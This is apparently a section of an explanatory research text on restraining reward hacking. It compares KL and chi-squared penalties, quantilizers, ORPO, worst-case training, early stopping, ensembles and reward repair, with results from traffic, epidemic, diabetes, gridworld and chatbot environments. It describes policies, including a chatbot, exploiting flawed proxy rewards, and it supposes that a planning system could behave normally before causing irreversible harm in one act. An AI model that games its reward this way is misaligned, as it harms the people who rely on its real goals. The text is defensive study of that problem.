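The KL penalty performs worst of the restraints because its rule is exponential. Weakening it enough to make pushing in rare also multiplies the share of stopping. The chi-squared penalty can remove pushing in completely while L for stopping is only 2.5 times as large as L for merging into a gap.

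The theoretical strength comes from the lower limit on true reward that Laidlaw and colleagues derived from the correlation. Removing the constants from that limit leaves the objective

J(π,R_proxy) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy √(1 − r²)

In the example, λ is 3.3 kilometres per hour. A designer needs the correlation r to calculate λ, but finding the best KL strength requires even more information, namely the true reward of every policy being compared.

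Overestimating r does more harm than underestimating it. If the designer believed r was 0.5 instead of 0.94, the penalty would be stronger and the true reward would be −2.03, slightly better than before. If the designer believed r was 0.999, the policy would stop in 3.3% of decisions and the true reward would be −2.33.

### Choosing at random from the best ordinary behaviour

The row for the top 10% describes a *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's behaviour by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction f, and picks from it at random, with the same relative frequencies as the reference policy. In the example, stopping is the fastest outcome and makes up 0.1 of the top 10 percentage points, and merging into a gap makes up the other 9.9.

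No outcome can become more than 1/f times as common as before. It follows that, for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/f) × expected cost under the reference policy

The guarantee doesn't depend on the proxy, so it doesn't require estimating the correlation. Stopping takes 10 minutes longer than merging into a gap and makes up 0.1% of reference behaviour, so the average delay is 0.01 minutes. With f = 10%, the average delay can be at most 0.1 minutes, which is exactly the delay in the table.

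The designer still has to choose f. The true reward is −2.02 for the top 50%, −3.00 for the top 1% and −12 for the top 0.1%, which consists entirely of stops. Best-of-ten sampling, which keeps the fastest of ten samples from the reference policy, gives −2.10, almost the same as the top 10%.

In a longer task, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has to rank and pick whole sequences of actions to keep any sequence from becoming more than ten times as common. If it picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps instead, a particular sequence can become ten billion times as common.

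### Occupancy-regularized policy optimization

Computing the chi-squared penalty is easy with three outcomes, but a traffic simulator has far too many states to count visits to each one. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore estimate the ratio L with a neural network. Their method, *occupancy-regularized policy optimization* (ORPO), repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and the reference policy, and collect the same number of trajectories from each.
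2. Train a second network, the *discriminator*, to tell which policy a state-action pair came from.
3. Estimate the chi-squared divergence from the discriminator's output.
4. Subtract a penalty from the proxy reward of each pair that the current policy visited.
5. Update the policy on these adjusted rewards with proximal policy optimization, a standard training method.

The discriminator gives each pair a number d, and training makes d high for pairs from the current policy and low for pairs from the reference policy. If m is the current policy's share of a pair and b the reference policy's, the pair contributes

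m log(1 + e^(−d)) + b log(1 + e^d)

to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives e^d = m/b, so a perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of L. The average of e^d − 1 over the current policy's visits is then the chi-squared divergence, and the adjusted reward is

R_proxy − (λ/√χ²)(e^d − 1)

The factor 1/√χ² appears because the objective contains the square root of the divergence. In the KL version, λd replaces the whole second term. The penalty for a pair that has become 50 times as common is therefore 49λ/√χ² under chi-squared and 3.9λ under KL.

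Sometimes e^d becomes too large to compute with. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore capped the penalty for each pair, and dropped the highest and lowest 1% of values when estimating the divergence. Training could not finish without the cap. Once a pair's penalty reaches the cap, it stops growing, however rare the pair is, which weakens the advantage of chi-squared. But raising or lowering the cap by a factor of ten hardly changed the results.

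### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in the traffic, epidemic and diabetes simulators, in a chatbot, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy in the grid world also rewards the robot for standing under a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered. The table gives the median true reward across five training runs at the best penalty strength.

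| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Diabetes (thousands) | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 7.32 | same as actions |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | same as actions |
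| *Reference policy* | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| *Trained on the true reward* | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not tested |

(The tomato figure for KL on occupancy comes from the full list of results. The paper's summary table gives 6.86, from a strength that wasn't the best.)

Each penalty, at its best strength, prevented the blocked ramp. The KL penalty on actions achieved 70% of the improvement from training on the true reward, and the chi-squared penalty on occupancy achieved 84%. In traffic, then, using a penalty matters much more than which one is used.

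The difference is larger in the diabetes simulator, where small reductions in insulin dose add up. Neither penalty on actions improved on the reference policy, but both penalties on occupancy brought the true reward most of the way to what training on it directly achieved. Laidlaw and colleagues also count the penalties on actions as failures in the epidemic simulator. The policy trained with the KL penalty on actions scored 0.06 above the reference policy, but its results varied by about that much between runs.

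Chi-squared did not always beat KL. When the penalty depended only on the states the epidemic policy visited, and not on its actions, KL scored −10.24 and chi-squared −10.68. In the tomato world, the policy trained with a chi-squared penalty on occupancy outscored the one trained on the true reward, so training on the true reward can't have found the best possible policy.

For the chatbot, a reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy and one with 8 billion served as the true reward. The larger model is itself only a better proxy, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on it because they found that a policy could hack it too. The two penalties had similar medians, but chi-squared was more reliable. GPT-4o mini compared each trained model's answers with those of the reference model. The five models trained with chi-squared won between 52% and 54% of comparisons, while the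 five trained with KL won between 12% and 54%, because one of the KL runs ended in reward hacking. Even the successful runs improved the answers only slightly.

### The strength that a designer would have chosen

These results use the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer could not have identified during training. The next table shows results for chi-squared on occupancy at different strengths, measured as λ/σ_proxy. The second column gives the correlation for which each strength would be theoretically correct.

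| λ/σ_proxy | Matching correlation | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Diabetes (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.999 | −54.35 | −11.65 | −93.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | −1.35 | −12.02 | −55.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | −1.15 | −12.18 | −47.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | −1.38 | −12.34 | −50.9 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.85 | −12.20 | −113.3 |
| *Reference policy* | | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |

In traffic, performance drops suddenly when the penalty is too weak. At a strength of 0.1, the median run was good, but at least one of the five went badly wrong. At 0.05, the median policy was almost as bad as with no penalty. Too strong a penalty gives up only part of the improvement. A designer who knew only that the correlation was positive could have used a strength of 1 and still beaten the reference policy.

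The same caution failed in the diabetes simulator, where a strength of 1 produced a policy worse than the reference. In theory this can't happen, because the reference policy has a penalized score of zero relative to itself. The best policy therefore scores at least zero, which at this strength rules out a loss of true reward for any positive correlation. The shortfall must come from the estimated ratio, the ceiling on the penalty, or training that didn't find the best policy.

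### When a KL penalty is enough

A KL penalty is much simpler to use with language models, because the models' probabilities give the ratio and no discriminator is needed. Whether the penalty is enough depends on the proxy's errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that it is enough if the errors are independent of the true reward, neither has heavy tails, and the true reward has no upper limit. Under these conditions, the true reward of the policy that maximizes the penalized proxy reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

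If the proxy reward has heavy tails, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To construct one, choose a high threshold t and give outcomes that score above t a total probability of 1/t. Leave the relative frequencies of all other outcomes unchanged. The average proxy reward rises by about 1 or more, because outcomes worth at least t now occur once in t times. The KL divergence is roughly

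(1/t) × log[(1/t) / P(score above t)]

Suppose the probability of a score above t falls as 1/t³ under the reference policy. If the new policy scores above t with probability 1/t, its divergence from the reference policy is about 0.013 for t = 1,000 and 0.00003 for t = 1,000,000. If the reference probability instead falls exponentially, as e^(−t), the divergence stays near 1 however large t is. Raising the new policy's probability from 1/t to 100/t gives an average score gain of 100, and with heavy tails the divergence still shrinks to zero as t grows.

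Kwa and colleagues call the result "catastrophic Goodhart". If the high scores are due to errors, the true reward is no better than under the reference policy, despite the enormous proxy reward. Such policies exist, but training won't necessarily find them. Other policies also score highly, and the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

A chi-squared penalty closes this particular loophole if the proxy has a finite standard deviation, because the average proxy reward can rise by at most √χ² standard deviations. In the example with 1/t³, the chi-squared divergence grows roughly in proportion to t, so a higher threshold leads to a larger penalty.

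To look for heavy tails in an existing reward model, Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences with high scores. The highest-scoring sequence got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for a chat model's ordinary responses, but the chat model would almost never write it. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model and would gain only 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so better exploits may exist.

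One remedy is to limit the reward to a fixed range, since a bounded reward can't have heavy tails. But this can distort the goal. For example, a trading program whose reward stops falling once losses reach a certain size gets no added penalty for larger losses.

The condition that errors are independent of the true reward is harder to satisfy. In the three-outcome example, the proxy has no heavy tails because there are only three speeds. But its largest error is on the worst outcome, so weakening the KL penalty eventually leads to harm. Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL penalties alone can't explain why language models trained on imperfect rewards have turned out as well as they have.

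### Training against the worst compatible reward

ORPO subtracts a penalty from one fixed proxy. Liu and colleagues instead train the policy to maximize its return under the worst true reward that fits the known correlation, using their exact formula for that worst case, t_worst, as the objective. ORPO's penalty has χ² under the root, while the penalty in t_worst has χ² − z², where z is the standardized gain in proxy reward. Under t_worst, a shift exactly in proportion to the proxy therefore incurs no penalty. In the three-outcome example, the best policy shifts this way until pushing in has no share left, at which point stopping has a share of 0.3%. The policy doesn't eliminate stopping because the correlation also fits a reward under which stopping is excellent.

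Both methods depend on the discriminator, and Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO program barely trained it. In the traffic environment, its loss stayed at about 1.4, close to the 1.39 (2 log 2) of a discriminator that outputs zero for every pair. With many more updates in each round, the loss fell below 0.2, so the two policies did differ and the original discriminator had learned almost nothing about the difference.

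An untrained discriminator underestimates the ratio for unfamiliar pairs, so the policy can visit them with little penalty. In the traffic simulator, the ORPO policy spent 0.038% of its time in pairs that the reference policy apparently never visits. Longer discriminator training cut this to 0.018%, and worst-case training with the better discriminator cut it to zero. In the epidemic and diabetes simulators, the discriminator detected no such pairs under any policy, but Liu and colleagues suspect it may have missed them.

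Less time in unfamiliar pairs didn't always mean a higher true reward:

| Policy | Traffic | Epidemic | Diabetes (thousands) | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 | 15.97 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 9.10 | 16.51 |
| ORPO with longer discriminator training | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | 7.96 | not tested |
| Worst-case training | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 8.24 | 16.32 |

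The traffic figures are on a different scale from those of Laidlaw and colleagues. Worst-case training beat the reference policy in all five environments, whereas ORPO did worse than the reference policy in the epidemic simulator. ORPO had a higher true reward than worst-case training in traffic, tomatoes and the chatbot. The comparison somewhat favours ORPO, because its penalty strength was tuned on the true reward, while Liu and colleagues chose the correlation for their own method using worst-case return.

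Worst-case training did much better than ORPO on the objective it optimizes. In traffic, with an assumed correlation of 0.3, its policy scored 268 standard deviations below the reference policy under the worst compatible reward, while ORPO's scored about 19,600 below. But keeping the reference policy would have scored zero, so either the trained policy is far from the best solution of its own objective or the estimated ratios are badly off. In both cases, the calculation doesn't show that the policy is safe.

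Liu and colleagues also tried a version for designers who know which features the true reward depends on but not their weights. The worst case is then chosen only from weighted sums of those features, which excludes many absurd rewards. In the epidemic simulator, this version reached a true reward of −9.90, the best result there. Its worst-case lead over the other policies shrank but did not disappear when the evaluation included political cost, a feature missing from training.

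### Stopping early

A designer can also leave the proxy unchanged and end training before the true reward falls. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop from their geometric picture of training. Suppose the true reward's direction is known to lie within an angle θ of the proxy's, and training is currently moving at an angle α to the proxy's direction. The true reward is certain to rise as long as α + θ is less than 90°, so the rule is to stop training when the sum reaches 90°.

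In the milder three-outcome example, where stopping adds 3.5 minutes, θ is 65°. The angle α is zero until the path turns at the boundary, where α becomes 71°. The rule therefore ends training at the turn, which has the highest true reward on the path, −2.90.

But always merging into a gap would give −2.00, and the path never goes near that policy. The proxy determines the path, and early stopping can only choose a point on it. At the best point, this car stops 60% of the time. The rule also needs an upper limit on an angle that involves the unknown true reward. If that limit is too high, training ends too soon.

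Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on their gold score as stopping training earlier, so the two restraints may partly duplicate each other in practice.

### Several reward models

When the proxy is a learned reward, several copies trained from different starting points often disagree about unfamiliar responses. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Thomas Coste and colleagues used this disagreement by scoring each response with several reward models and optimizing either the lowest score or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. This nearly eliminated over-optimization in best-of-n sampling. It was also reduced in reinforcement learning, where adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

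The method fails if all the models make the same mistake. In the three-outcome example, suppose five reward models each fit a straight line to records without any stops. Their predictions for stopping are then identical, and all are wrong by 11 minutes. More varied models would help, but models trained on the same comparisons tend to share the gaps in those comparisons.

In Liu and colleagues' chatbot experiment, an ensemble reached a true reward of 16.12, only slightly above the reference model's 15.97 and below both ORPO and worst-case training. They point out that an ensemble can also be combined with a penalized method by supplying it with a better proxy.

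### New feedback on new behaviour

All of these methods keep the policy near the states that people have already judged. The alternative is to let the policy move away from those states and have people judge the new ones it reaches. In the three-outcome example, the reference policy stops so rarely that a record of 200 decisions has only an 18% chance of containing a stop. Once optimization has raised the share of stops to 1.4%, the chance is 94%. Optimization then shows the designer the proxy's worst error while the harm is still small.

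The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the designer's original proxy and adds a correction learned from people's comparisons of behaviour. This can take much less feedback than learning a reward from scratch, because most of the proxy may already be right. In the three-outcome example, an 11-minute cut in the reward for stopping would be enough.

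Feedback of this kind comes after the behaviour. A designer can notice and clear a blocked ramp, but the correction comes too late for a car that has driven off a cliff. Gradual training usually produces a few bad attempts before many, which serves as a warning. A system that plans ahead may give no such warning. It could behave normally until it finds a plan with a high proxy reward, then do all the damage in a single irreversible act before anyone has judged anything similar. Testing in a simulator lets the first mistake happen safely, provided the simulator contains the opportunity for it and the system behaves there as it would outside.

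A detector could in principle flag the harmful policy instead. But on the ramp, the detectors that Pan and colleagues built, which compare a policy's action probabilities with those of a trusted policy, performed close to chance. One likely reason is that braking and waiting on a ramp are ordinary actions, and the harmful policy differs in how long it keeps the car there. A comparison of occupancy measures would reflect that difference more directly.

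### What the restraint gives up

The strength of a penalty depends on the correlation r, which a designer can estimate only by finding out the true reward for a sample of reference behaviour. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose r without such an estimate, and suggest starting with a moderate value. In their traffic experiment, a policy trained assuming r = 0.9 did far worse in its worst case than one trained assuming r = 0.3, even when they evaluated both at r = 0.9.

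The reference policy also limits what a penalized policy can achieve. A policy guaranteed to do at least as well as a nearly optimal reference policy is nearly optimal too, but the same guarantee means little when the reference policy is poor. In the epidemic simulator, the reference policy imitated a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments had used in the pandemic. Its true reward was −12.26, while a policy trained on the true reward reached −2.65. The best penalized policy achieved about a fifth of that improvement.

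Useful new strategies are also unfamiliar. Suppose the rare outcome in the three-outcome example were not stopping but a perfectly timed merge at 90 kilometres per hour, with a delay of only 1 minute. Maximizing speed without limit would then be best, giving a true reward of −1. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% would still merge in the ordinary way 99% of the time and get −1.99. It uses no information about the true reward, so it would pick the perfect merge only as often as it picked stopping.

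A designer who knows the correlation can use the chi-squared penalty to distinguish the two cases. With the perfect merge, speed and delay agree exactly, so r is 1 and the penalty disappears. But the designer can learn this only by observing and rating the rare outcome, because records without it would give a correlation of 1 in both cases. If the reference policy never makes the perfect merge, the chi-squared divergence is infinite for any policy that does, and no finite penalty strength permits it.

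Keeping a policy near familiar states can prevent an improvement even when the improvement uses only familiar actions. In the two-state construction by Laidlaw and colleagues, the reference policy already chooses the good action three times out of four. Always choosing it would be better, but a designer who maximizes the guarantee keeps the reference policy.
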